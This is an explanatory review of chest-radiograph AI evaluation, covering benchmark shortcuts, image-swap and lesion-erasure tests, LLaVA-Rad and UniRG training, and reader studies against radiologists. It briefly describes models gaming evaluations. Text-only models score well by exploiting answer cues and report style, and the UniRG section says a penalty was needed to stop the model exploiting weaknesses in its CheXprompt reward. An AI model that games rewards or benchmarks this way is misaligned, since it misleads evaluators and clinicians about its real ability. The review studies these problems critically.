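| Qwen2.5-VL | 65.6% | 51.1% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.3% | 62.2% | 85.7% | 62.2% | 59.6% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 47.5% | 36.4% | 79.5% | 62.2% | 37.1% |

MedGemma's 20-point lead over Gemini is exaggerated because their overall scores appear to be calculated differently. MedGemma's score matches an average over all questions, while the other three models' scores match an average of their results on the five question types. Geometry questions are rare, but they make up a fifth of Gemini's overall score, and Gemini scored 46.9% on them. Averaged over all questions, Gemini would score about 71%, which would reduce the gap to 12 points.

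The answers to the questions about absent findings seem easy to guess. Phi-3.5-vision, a small general-purpose model, scored nearly 80% on these questions, but on those about present findings it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model may be able to answer many of the absent-finding questions by choosing the rarest condition on the list.

Pal and colleagues also gave 200 cases to three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. MedGemma scored 83.8% and the residents scored 77.3%, 69.7% and 65.7%. Pal and colleagues describe this as the first time AI has consistently surpassed experts at reading chest films. That claim is too strong, because the residents had not finished their training and MedGemma beat the best of them by only about 13 questions, a gap that could be due to chance.

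### Answers about missing images

A more serious doubt about ReXVQA came in March 2026, when Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues published *Mirage*. They asked leading models 200 questions about images they had not attached, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90–100% of the time.

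GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest radiograph with no image attached, and it wrote a complete report describing clear lungs, a normal heart and no effusion. If an upload failed, a doctor could mistake such a report for a normal result. The companies' chat websites flagged missing images more often than their APIs did, but this advantage seemed to disappear when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

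Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six public benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. If a model scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with the images, random guessing would still score about 50%, which is 62.5% of the model's score.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 training questions from the ReXVQA benchmark, without the films. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier multimodal models and outscored the human readers' average by more than 10 percentage points. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

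Asadi and colleagues don't identify the clues the model used. One possibility is that the right answers come from real reports while GPT-4o made up the wrong ones, so the two may differ in length, detail or plausibility. A model trained on enough examples could learn to recognise the difference.

A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read chest radiographs. But the result doesn't show that MedGemma or Gemini ignored the images. The text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro came out before the benchmark existed and could not have been trained on its questions. MedGemma may have beaten Gemini by reading the images better, by guessing better, or both. The same uncertainty applies to the near-tie between Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 on the closed questions that Mall and colleagues used, since a language model wrote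 those too.

There is also direct evidence that images help. Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models could answer without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000 questions in a general medical benchmark with five options per question. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 41% of these 514 correctly, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

### How an image-swap test works

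Taking the image away shows what a model does without a film, but not whether it uses one when it has it. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, therefore kept each question the same and replaced the film with another patient's. They asked, for example, whether a film showed a pneumothorax. They made two replacements:

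- In the same-label swap, the new film has the same correct answer, so a good reader's answer should stay the same.
- In the opposite-label swap, the new film has the opposite correct answer, so a good reader's answer should change.

Only questions that the model got right at first count towards the results. The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of those answers that stay the same after the same-label swap. The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap. The swap specificity premium (SSP) combines them:

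SSP = OFR − (100% − UAR)

The score is the percentage of answers that change when they should, minus the percentage that change when they shouldn't. A perfect reader scores 100, and a model that gives the same answer for every film scores 0.

Suppose a tester asks three models whether each of ten films shows a pleural effusion. Eight of the films do, and each model gets eight answers right. The tester then makes both swaps for the questions each model got right.

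| Model | Right at first | Same answer after same-label swap | Different answer after opposite-label swap | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 (UAR 75%) | 4 of 8 (OFR 50%) | 25 points |
| B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 8 (UAR 100%) | 0 of 8 (OFR 0%) | 0 points |
| C | 8 of 10 | 6 of 8 (UAR 75%) | 2 of 8 (OFR 25%) | 0 points |

All three models are 80% accurate. Model B always answers "yes" without using the film. Model C's answer can change when the film is replaced, but it is just as likely to change when the correct answer stays the same as when the correct answer changes. Only model A's answers follow the effusion, and only loosely. It is correct on 10 of the 16 replacement films, while guessing would get about 8.

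### Results for general-purpose and medical models

Lotfinia and colleagues used 2,548 yes-or-no questions about MIMIC-CXR films. The swap results are based on the 1,852 questions about findings. The other 696 are about whether a sentence describes the film correctly. The text-only control is MedGemma-27B without images. The image-only classifier uses RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest films, and can answer only the questions about findings.

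| System | Type | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | General-purpose | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | General-purpose | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Medical | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | Control | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
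| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 clearly used the films, but not reliably. When the correct answer changed, they kept giving the old one about half the time. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it changed. A repeat with CheXpert films put each system in the same category as before.

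The text-only control scored 55.3%, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral and within 3 points of MedGemma-1.5. This was only slightly better than answering "no" to every question, which would have scored 52.0%. But on the 452 questions where the finding was present, the control scored 91.8%, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question about a finding.

Ranking models by accuracy can put them in the wrong order. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 7 points higher than MedGemma-1.5's, although MedGemma's answers followed the films more closely. The questions about sentences probably explain this. The right answer was "no" for 576 of these 696 questions. Across all 696, Qwen3-VL was 29 points more accurate than the control but no better in balanced accuracy, so it seems to have gained mainly by answering "no" often.

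The same effect can distort comparisons with radiologists. On 200 films, half of which showed the finding in question, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50–73%. On another 80 films, all of which showed the finding, the majority answer of three radiologists was right 76% of the time. The text-only control scored 84%, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes".

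### What the swaps can miss

A model can change its answer without detecting the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues chose the replacement films only by the finding in the question, so the films could also differ in devices, other diseases or the direction of the X-rays. Many patients with a pneumothorax have a chest drain, so a model could respond to the drain instead. When the comparison included only films taken from the same direction, the SSP of the four systems that used the films fell to 16–34 points. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) includes a stricter swap, in which the replacement film looks similar but has a different correct answer.

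Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 18–34% of the correct answers from Gemma-4, Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror position in the other half of the chest, changed 10–15%. The models therefore relied partly on the marked area. They may also have used it when their answers didn't change, since covering it changed only 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of another's, and signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box.

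Showing the models a photograph of a cat was less informative. Gemma-4 usually refused to answer, often with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen3-VL and MedGemma-1.5 answered "no" to every question about a finding, so their accuracy on those questions was the share whose correct answer was "no".

### Erasing the finding

Lotfinia and colleagues tested only open models. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial ones, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a version of Gemini 4. The images included chest films, colonoscopy, breast ultrasound and brain scans. For each of 219 images, software removed the finding and filled the gap to match its surroundings. As a control, the software made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and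 left the finding intact.

The models still reported the erased finding in 41–62% of the images. The three models the team examined in more detail did so in at least 31% of cases for every type of image, including chest films. The main measure was the share of erased images for which a model stopped reporting the finding, minus the same share for the control edits. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.47, where 1 is perfect and 0 means erasing the finding had no more effect than a control edit.

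Imperfect erasing partly explains these rates. Specialists checked 36 of the edited images and still saw the finding in 16. On the other 20, the models still reported it 43% of the time. Many of their answers must therefore come from the rest of the image or from traces too faint for the specialists to see. However, 20 images of several kinds are too few to give a reliable rate for chest films.

When the image was plain grey, all nine models asked for a better one and none reported a finding. This looks like an improvement on the models in *Mirage*, but the two tests were different. Gurram and colleagues' instructions explicitly allowed the models to ask for another image, and their models received a blank image, whereas those in *Mirage* received none.

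### Free-text reports

A report generator has no answer options to exploit, but it can still write a standard normal report without using the image. On the mostly normal Indiana films, such a report scored almost as well as MAIRA-2's output. If the generator also receives the reason for the examination, it can guess the likely disease from that.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, tested whether report generators rely on the image, using 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies. They had several generators write one report from the real film and another from a blank image, then scored both on the inverse of RadCliQ, where higher is better. The score of CheXLoc, the team's own specialised model, fell by 0.434 without the film. The other models' scores fell by 0.019 to 0.235, so at least one scored almost as well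 without the film as with it.

CheXLoc scored 1.226 with the real films, which implies a score of about 0.79 with blank ones. MAIRA-2, an established specialised system, scored 0.694 with the real films. By this measure, CheXLoc wrote better reports from blank films than MAIRA-2 did from real ones. CheXLoc learned to write from MIMIC-CXR reports alone, so it probably gained much of its score by imitating their wording. A model can therefore raise its free-text score with the same kind of shortcut that works on closed questions.

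In an example published by Liu and colleagues, CheXLoc, MAIRA-2, CheXagent and MedGemma-4B reported no abnormalities for a blank image, while MedVersa invented some. They consider a normal report reasonable because a blank image contains no sign of disease. In a hospital, however, a normal report could be more dangerous than an obviously wrong one, since nobody would have a reason to check whether the image had loaded.

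### Whether specialised models pass more often

Medical training doesn't guarantee that a model uses the image. In the swap test, MedGemma-1.5 did about as well as Gemma-4, and LLaVA-Med failed completely. When Gurram and colleagues erased findings, the medical models Lingshu-7B and MedGemma-1.5 scored 0.42 and 0.28, within the range of the commercial general-purpose models. Both models also recognised fewer of the findings that were present.

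The RAD-DINO classifier, which was trained only on chest films, had the best result in the swap test. It never receives the question's wording, so the wording can't influence its answers. Most of the replacement films were in its training data, which could have improved its result. But on the main set of original questions, it was no more accurate for films it had trained on than for others.

Gurram and colleagues trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on images with erased findings to teach it to notice when evidence is missing. It scored 0.76 on their test, but it did no better than its base model on unedited pairs of colonoscopy images, one with a polyp and one without. It may have learned partly to recognise edited images.

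Lotfinia and colleagues did not test dedicated report generators such as Harrison.Rad or MAIRA-2, or any commercial general-purpose model. A hospital could test these systems itself, because the swap test needs only labelled films and the system's answers. For a report generator, someone would have to check whether each report mentions the finding, and whether the finding disappears from the report when the new film doesn't show it.

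## Why a small model trained on chest films can beat a large general one

LLaVA-Rad, a report generator from Microsoft, has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It can run on a single graphics processor inside a hospital, yet it scores much higher than GPT-4V on the usual tests of chest reports. *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model* (Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues, 2024; final version in Nature Communications, 2025) describes its training in enough detail to explain some of that advantage.

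LLaVA-Rad was probably trained on far more chest films than a general-purpose model, and it may receive a more detailed image. It has also learned radiologists' phrasing and the habits of the hospital that supplied the main test. Training on more films or receiving more detailed images should help a model read films better, but copying the test hospital's habits only raises its score.

### How Microsoft trained LLaVA-Rad

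LLaVA-Rad has the same three parts as MAIRA-1: an image encoder, an adapter and the language model Vicuna-7B. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues trained them in stages on eight A100 processors.

1. The encoder learned from 697,435 chest films, each paired with a text. Its training was contrastive, which means that it learned to match each film to its own text rather than to the texts of other films. This took 8 hours.
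2. The adapter learned to convert the encoder's output for the language model, while the other two parts stayed fixed. The system received only the film, so it could not guess findings from the reason for the examination. This took 4 hours.
3. The adapter and the language model learned to write the findings from the film and the reason for the examination. This took 16 hours.

Only about 443,000 of the 697,000 pairs contain real reports. The other 255,000 contain sentences generated from labels, such as "Pneumothorax is present". The encoder was trained on all the pairs, which include films from several countries, but the later stages, in which LLaVA-Rad learned to write reports, used only MIMIC-CXR, which comes from one Boston hospital. Microsoft Research warns in the model card, *LLaVA-Rad*, that reporting styles vary between regions, and advises users to test the model on their own patients.

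The standard software could extract a findings section from the Boston reports for only 162,969 training images. GPT-4 sorted messy reports into sections, repaired broken words and removed references to earlier films, which added 237,073 image–text pairs. Many images appear twice, once with each version of the report. The cleaning was imperfect, and even the example answer in GPT-4's instructions still describes a bruised lung as "grossly stable", which compares it with an earlier film.

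### Scores against GPT-4V and Med-PaLM M

The table gives scores on MIMIC-CXR, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Score | LLaVA-Rad | Med-PaLM M | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXbert F1, 14 categories, micro | 57.3 | 53.6 | 35.5 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 categories, macro | 39.5 | 39.8 | 20.4 |
| CheXbert F1, five common findings, macro | 47.7 | 51.6 | 19.6 |
| RadGraph F1 | 29.4 | 26.7 | 13.2 |
| ROUGE-L | 30.6 | 27.3 | 13.2 |
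| BLEU-4 | 15.4 | 11.3 | 1.9 |

GPT-4V trails LLaVA-Rad by more on scores that depend more on wording. Its micro F1 for findings is 62% of LLaVA-Rad's, while its BLEU-4 score is only 12% of LLaVA-Rad's. Part of the gap must therefore come from phrasing, though GPT-4V is also much worse at naming the right findings.

Med-PaLM M, Google's medical generalist model, is a better test of the effect of size. It has 84 billion parameters, 12 times as many as LLaVA-Rad, and it also trained on MIMIC-CXR. The two score about equally on findings. LLaVA-Rad is ahead on the micro average, and Med-PaLM M is ahead on the macro averages, which give rarer findings more weight. The comparison is only approximate because, as Hyland and colleagues point out, Google's test set also included side views as separate examples.

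LLaVA-Rad's lead over Med-PaLM M on RadGraph F1 is doubtful, because the two models seem to have been scored with different versions of the metric. Hyland and colleagues calculated both versions for MAIRA-1, which scored 29.6 on the version apparently used for LLaVA-Rad and 24.3 on the one they compare with Med-PaLM M's 26.7. LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-1 score almost the same on the first version, so LLaVA-Rad would probably trail Med-PaLM M on the second.

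In this comparison, the larger model's extra 77 billion parameters brought no clear benefit once both models had trained on the same hospital's reports. This doesn't show that small models read films better than large ones.

### CheXprompt

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues also built CheXprompt, which has GPT-4 count the errors in a generated report. It uses the same six error types as GREEN and counts clinically significant and insignificant errors separately. The prompt contains five example pairs of reports with average error counts to show GPT-4 how strictly to count.

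To check CheXprompt, the researchers compared its error counts with those of the six radiologists in ReXVal. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. CheXprompt scored above 0.75 for all errors and above 0.70 for significant ones, while ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ scored no more than 0.57. Agreement was much worse with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, because it counted too many errors.

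The researchers then left out one radiologist at a time and compared that person's counts with the average of the other five. The radiologists differed from that average by 0.71 errors per report, and GPT-4 Turbo by 0.55. GPT-4 Turbo was significantly closer than three of the radiologists and not significantly different from the other three. Its counts are therefore typical of a radiologist's, which is what a scoring tool needs, but it isn't necessarily a better judge, because anyone who counts with average strictness will be close to the average.

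CheXprompt found fewer errors in LLaVA-Rad's reports than in GPT-4V's, but ReXVal contains no chatbot answers, so it is less certain that the tool counts GPT-4V's errors fairly. CheXprompt also found clinically significant errors in all but 6.8% of LLaVA-Rad's own reports on MIMIC-CXR. Some of those errors were unavoidable, because the reference reports mention changes since earlier films that LLaVA-Rad never received.

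### Exposure to films and image detail

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much that part contributed. LLaVA-Rad is cheap enough to train that its developers could run eight ablations. The most informative ones are below.

| Version | Findings F1 (micro, 14 categories) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLaVA-Rad | 57.3 | 30.6 |
| Encoder trained on Boston films only | 55.5 | 30.6 |
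| No chest training for the encoder | 55.6 | 30.3 |
| BiomedCLIP encoder | 49.6 | 29.3 |
| CLIP encoder, trained on general images | 49.8 | 29.1 |
| Original reports only | 55.7 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4-cleaned reports only | 56.2 | 26.3 |

Replacing the encoder with CLIP or BiomedCLIP lowers the score on findings by nearly 8 points, which Zambrano Chaves and colleagues take as evidence for a chest-specific encoder. But the version without chest training loses only 1.7 points. It presumably used the encoder's starting point, DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million ordinary images. If so, training on chest films accounts for less than a quarter of the advantage over CLIP.

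Resolution may explain much of the rest. LLaVA-Rad's encoder receives images 518 pixels wide, while models of this family usually work at 224 or 336. The developers never changed resolution alone, so they can't separate its effect from the effect of the encoder's design. MAIRA-1's ablations have the same problem. When Hyland and colleagues replaced CLIP with the chest encoder RAD-DINO, the findings F1 rose from 46.4 to 52.2, but the number of image tokens also rose from 576 to 1,369. A larger adapter then added 2.4 points, and paraphrased training reports added 1.1.

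Two other studies isolate the effect of resolution by using the same type of chest encoder at different image sizes. *RadZero* (2025) compared 224 with 518 pixels and found that the larger images helped the model locate and outline findings. *Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (2024) found that RAD-DINO got worse at detecting pneumothorax and chest tubes as resolution fell. The thin line that marks a pneumothorax can vanish when software shrinks the film. These studies tested encoders rather than finished reports, so they don't show how much of LLaVA-Rad's score comes from resolution.

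Training on chest films can also help even when the images aren't more detailed. In the image-swap test by Lotfinia and colleagues, the RAD-DINO classifier did best although its films were only 224 pixels wide before software enlarged them. RAD-DINO had learned from about 590,000 MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert films without any reports or labels, so knowledge of how reports are phrased can't explain its result. However, the classifier's final step learned from the test hospital's labels, and the general-purpose models did not.

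### Information lost inside the model

A model can also lose information after it takes in the image. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Hype*, traced this loss in 14 open medical models. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal activity after each layer to test whether a disease could still be identified from it. One of their three test sets had 5,856 chest films of children aged one to five, either normal or with pneumonia.

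The adapter lost almost no information. The encoder lost more on the chest films, where information sometimes declined from layer to layer. The language model sometimes lost more still, and its final answers were rarely as good as the information in its last layer would have allowed. This fits the earlier finding that Qwen2.5-VL's internal activity contained signs of a pneumothorax that the model never reported, a kind of failure that a sharper image alone would not correct.

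Zhu and colleagues also compared the medical models with 23 conventional image classifiers. The medical models struggled to match the classifiers' average, despite having far more parameters and training data. But tasks with two or three fixed answers may have suited the classifiers.

### Phrasing and the style of the test hospital

LLaVA-Rad's ablations also show that wording can change a score without changing how well the model reads films. The version trained only on GPT-4-cleaned reports identified findings slightly better than the one trained only on the originals, with an F1 of 56.2 against 55.7, but its ROUGE-L score was 4.7 points lower because the test reports were in the original style. A hospital might well prefer the model trained on cleaned reports.

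Information about what a report should mention also matters. MAIRA-1's RadGraph F1 was 27.8 on films that came with a reason for the examination and 19.2 on films without one, while its findings F1 hardly differed, at 56.3 and 55.0. The stated reason seems to have helped mainly by indicating which normal and abnormal details the radiologist would write about. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because the two groups contain different films.

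Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of reporting style in *Reporting Practice Matters*. They had a language model rewrite the reference reports in up to 12 ways, for example by shortening the list of normal findings or adding headings. They kept the films and the generated reports the same. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found differences that could affect treatment in only six.

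Rewriting the reference reports changed the ranking of nine specialised and medical models, including LLaVA-Rad. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra was clearly ahead of CheXOne on RadCliQ with the original references. Across the 12 rewrites, CheXOne was clearly ahead in six, Libra was clearly ahead in two, and the models tied in four. In another example, a report's GREEN score fell from 0.833 to 0 when the reference summarised the normal findings more briefly. CRIMSON, which ignores normal findings, was the most stable score.

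Small differences in wording can affect a model's score. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and mediastinum together, in 59.6% of its reports on ReXGradient, while MedGemma-4B used it in 0.7%. When the reference reports also described the two together, MedVersa's RadCliQ result improved and MedGemma's got worse.

Jeong and colleagues didn't test any general-purpose models, so they can't say how much of GPT-4V's deficit comes from style. Style could explain much of the deficit on BLEU or RadCliQ. It is a weaker explanation for a low CheXbert F1, and it can't explain why general-purpose models miss a pneumothorax when asked a yes-or-no question.

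### Training on scores for whole reports

LLaVA-Rad learned by predicting the next word of radiologists' reports. This training gives a phrase such as "the heart size is normal" as much weight as an equally long description of a tumour, and it rewards copying the hospital's style. Reinforcement learning instead has the model write complete reports, scores them and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

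Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, applied this method, which they call UniRG, to Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate reports. Then it wrote 16 reports for each case, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. The reward in the first round was

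reward = 0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × CheXbert similarity + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

In the second round, they added 0.5 / (number of CheXprompt errors + 1), which is 0.5 for a report without errors, 0.25 for one error and 0.125 for three. They also penalised large departures from the first round's model, to stop the new model from exploiting weaknesses in CheXprompt.

A smaller experiment on MIMIC-CXR separates what imitation and reinforcement learning contribute.

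| Training | CheXbert similarity | RadGraph F1 | Inverse RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.242 | 0.102 | 0.625 |
| Imitation | 0.426 | 0.236 | 0.962 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.435 | 0.198 | 0.950 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.478 | 0.267 | 1.110 |

Reinforcement learning alone matched the reference findings slightly better than imitation did, but its RadGraph F1 was lower. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower score to RadGraph's sensitivity to exact wording, which imitation teaches more directly. Combining the two methods worked best, although it also involved more training.

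These gains need independent confirmation because the rewards used in training are almost the same scores that measure the result. The finished model, UniRG-CXR, also did better on a score it had not trained on, and on 11,815 studies from American hospitals outside its training data. Four radiologists provided the most useful check by rating reports for CheXpert Plus films.

| Model | Inverse RadCliQ, unseen hospitals | Radiologists' overall rating (1–5) | Significant false findings per report | Significant omissions per report |
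|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 1.11 | 3.92 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 3.77 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 0.89 | 3.56 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 0.92 | 3.41 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

GPT-5 came last on the automatic score, RadCliQ, but the radiologists rated it above both MedVersa and MedGemma. This is what one would expect if RadCliQ scores GPT-5 lower for its style, although the films differed, so the comparison is not a clean test of the metric. The radiologists also confirmed that UniRG-CXR's advantage went beyond style, since it made about 40% fewer significant false findings than GPT-5. UniRG-CXR may have benefited from training on other films from the same collection.

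Automatic scores can also reward a model for repeating text it was given. When a patient had at least four earlier examinations, copying the previous report scored 0.90 on inverse RadCliQ. GPT-5 had that report and both the old and new films, and scored only 0.92. UniRG-CXR scored 1.39, so it must have added something that wasn't in the old report.

### How Harrison.ai trained Harrison.Rad 1.5

Mall and colleagues describe another three-stage method. Harrison.ai first trained a language model on radiology reports so that it learned the vocabulary before receiving any images. Next, the company trained an image encoder by contrastive learning on about six million pairs of images and reports. Finally, it combined the two and trained the system on about 18 million conversations based on real cases, in which the model had to detect, locate and compare abnormalities.

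The second stage used many "hard negatives", wrong descriptions that closely resemble the right one. If a film shows a small left effusion, "small right effusion" is a harder negative than "broken collarbone". An encoder can reject the broken collarbone using only coarse features of the film, but it has to detect where the fluid is to reject the wrong side. The company began with easy contrasts and gradually made them harder. For the conversations, it included more cases of rare findings.

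This could plausibly improve the model's reading rather than its style, but the report contains little evidence that it does. In the only ablation mentioned, separate training on image captions made no difference. Harrison.Rad 1.5's lead in the company's simulated examination could therefore come from the hard negatives, the conversations or the number of films. Mall and colleagues credit "large-scale, clinically curated" data, but describe no experiment that varied its amount or quality.

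### Exceptions on both sides

Training on chest films often isn't enough. Like LLaVA-Rad, CheXagent has 7 billion parameters, and it trained on 28 public datasets, but Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that its findings F1 was 39.3, not far above GPT-4V's 35.5. Khovanova and colleagues report that CXR-LLaVA trained on 374,881 labelled films and 217,699 reports, yet it missed nearly all the nodules in their test. Both models resemble LLaVA-Rad in size and purpose, so the details of training must matter.

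Other specialised models do well only on films similar to those they were trained on. MoERad-IU, which led on the Indiana films, scored little better than GPT-4o on the Boston ones. In a stricter test, though, LLaVA-Rad beat GPT-4V on 2,163 Indiana studies that were not used in its training.

General-purpose models have also improved without any known radiology training. GPT-5.2 outscored most of the medical models in the ClinFusion comparison, and Qwen3-VL-32B outperformed a medical version of its predecessor. But on the 11,815 unseen studies, GPT-5 scored slightly below GPT-4o, with an inverse RadCliQ of 0.71 against 0.76.

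### Adapting a general model or giving it tools

Training a general-purpose model on chest reports can close most of the gap. LLaVA, the general model on which LLaVA-Rad's design is based, had a findings F1 of 22.9 without such training. When LLaVA was trained further on the same Boston reports as LLaVA-Rad, it reached 51.1, closing about four fifths of the gap to LLaVA-Rad's 57.3. UniRG-CXR overtook the established specialised models, although it started from a general-purpose model without a separate chest encoder. The distinction between the two kinds of system is therefore not sharp, because training can turn a general-purpose model into a specialised one.

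Broad medical training helps much less. LLaVA-Med is an early version of LLaVA adapted using images and captions from medical papers. When Hyland and colleagues trained both models on chest reports, LLaVA-Med scored a findings F1 of 42.7 and the original scored 43.6, so the medical material brought no measurable benefit. Zhu and colleagues also list the limited effect of medical adaptation among the main obstacles for such models. The benefit seems to come from training on chest films and their reports, not on medicine in general.

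A hospital can't retrain a closed model such as GPT-5 in this way, but it can connect the model to specialised tools. Results with such tools are mixed. They clearly helped ClinFusion on only one of its two collections, and MedRAX, which relies on them, had the highest hallucination rate in Hong's 2026 reader study. A classifier can flag a likely pneumothorax, but the language model still has to report it correctly and add nothing false.

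## Comparing specialised systems with radiologists and deciding on use

A specialised system that writes better reports than GPT-4o may still write worse ones than the radiologists whose work it would change. A hospital therefore needs to compare the system's reports with radiologists' reports on the same radiographs. If its radiologists will edit the system's drafts, it also needs to know how many of the drafts' errors they miss.

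### Five medical models in a Seoul emergency department

Lim and colleagues had three thoracic radiologists rate reports on their 478 emergency patients. Five medical models had each written reports for the study, and the hospital's radiologists had written theirs during routine work. The models received one frontal film per patient and no other information. The raters did not know who or what had written each report.

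In the table, an unacceptable miss is a RADPEER score of 3b, a clinically significant error that a reader should usually avoid.

| Source | Median length (words) | Unacceptable misses | Acceptable with minor edits at most | Acceptable unchanged | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% |
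| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% |

AIRead's reports had fewer than half as many unacceptable misses as the radiologists' reports. MedGemma came close to the radiologists. When understandable but clinically significant misses also counted, MedGemma's rate was 27.9% and the radiologists' was 30.3%, which is not a significant difference. The other three models were clearly worse.

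Clear language did not indicate accuracy. Lingshu had the most unacceptable misses, yet the raters found the language clear in 88.0% of its reports, compared with only 69.7% of MedGemma's. On one film with a large pneumothorax, MedGemma suggested that the collapsed lung might be a tumour, infection, fluid or consolidation.

Lim and colleagues excluded 19 patients because the original reports compared the film with an earlier one, which partly explains the radiologists' near-perfect score for unsupported statements. The models' rates are easier to compare with one another, though MAIRA-2 ran without the earlier films and side views it normally uses.

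### Findings confirmed by CT

The CT scans show that AIRead and the radiologists made different trade-offs. Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity.

| Finding on CT | Patients | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 60.7% / 85.1% | 77.8% / 70.6% | 76.7% / 47.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 43.1% / 97.5% | 68.3% / 92.0% | 71.8% / 75.0% |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 20.5% / 97.0% | 36.6% / 87.4% | 26.8% / 82.8% |
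| Cardiomegaly | 75 | 21.3% / 98.3% | 86.7% / 77.9% | 73.3% / 81.1% |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 77.8% / 99.8% | 77.8% / 100% | 22.2% / 98.1% |

AIRead detected 44 more lung opacities than the radiologists did, but also raised 32 more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile in an emergency department where more than half the patients have an opacity. It would be worse in a screening clinic, where few patients have an opacity and false alarms could affect many healthy people.

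The radiologists' sensitivity for cardiomegaly was probably low because they left enlarged hearts out of their five-word reports. For pneumothorax, which a radiologist would rarely leave out on purpose, AIRead and the radiologists each reported seven of the nine cases.

### Was the comparison fair to the radiologists?

Residents, who are still training, wrote most of the original reports until February 2024, when a nationwide strike by medical students, residents and fellows left board-certified specialists to cover the emergency department on top of their usual work. Lim and colleagues warn that the extra workload may have made the radiologists look worse than they normally are.

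However, the strike can't explain AIRead's lead. For the 358 patients from before the strike, raters recorded an unacceptable miss in 13.3% of their ratings of radiologists' reports and 5.6% of their ratings of AIRead's. For the 120 patients from the strike period, the figures were 15.8% and 4.4%. A bigger problem is that specialists weren't working under normal conditions in either period. AIRead did better than trainees and overstretched specialists at one hospital, which is weaker evidence than doing better than rested specialists would be.

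Some of the radiologists may also have had the advantage of seeing the patient's CT scan, which the models never received, before finalising their reports.

The short Korean reporting style could also have affected the ratings. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their raters may have preferred reports like those they write themselves, and one rater consistently gave MedGemma's long lists low marks for clarity. AIRead was trained on about 14 million films and reports, many of them from 11 Korean hospitals, and its reports were almost as brief as the radiologists'. American raters might have rated MedGemma higher, but reporting style wouldn't account for Lingshu missing all nine pneumothoraces.

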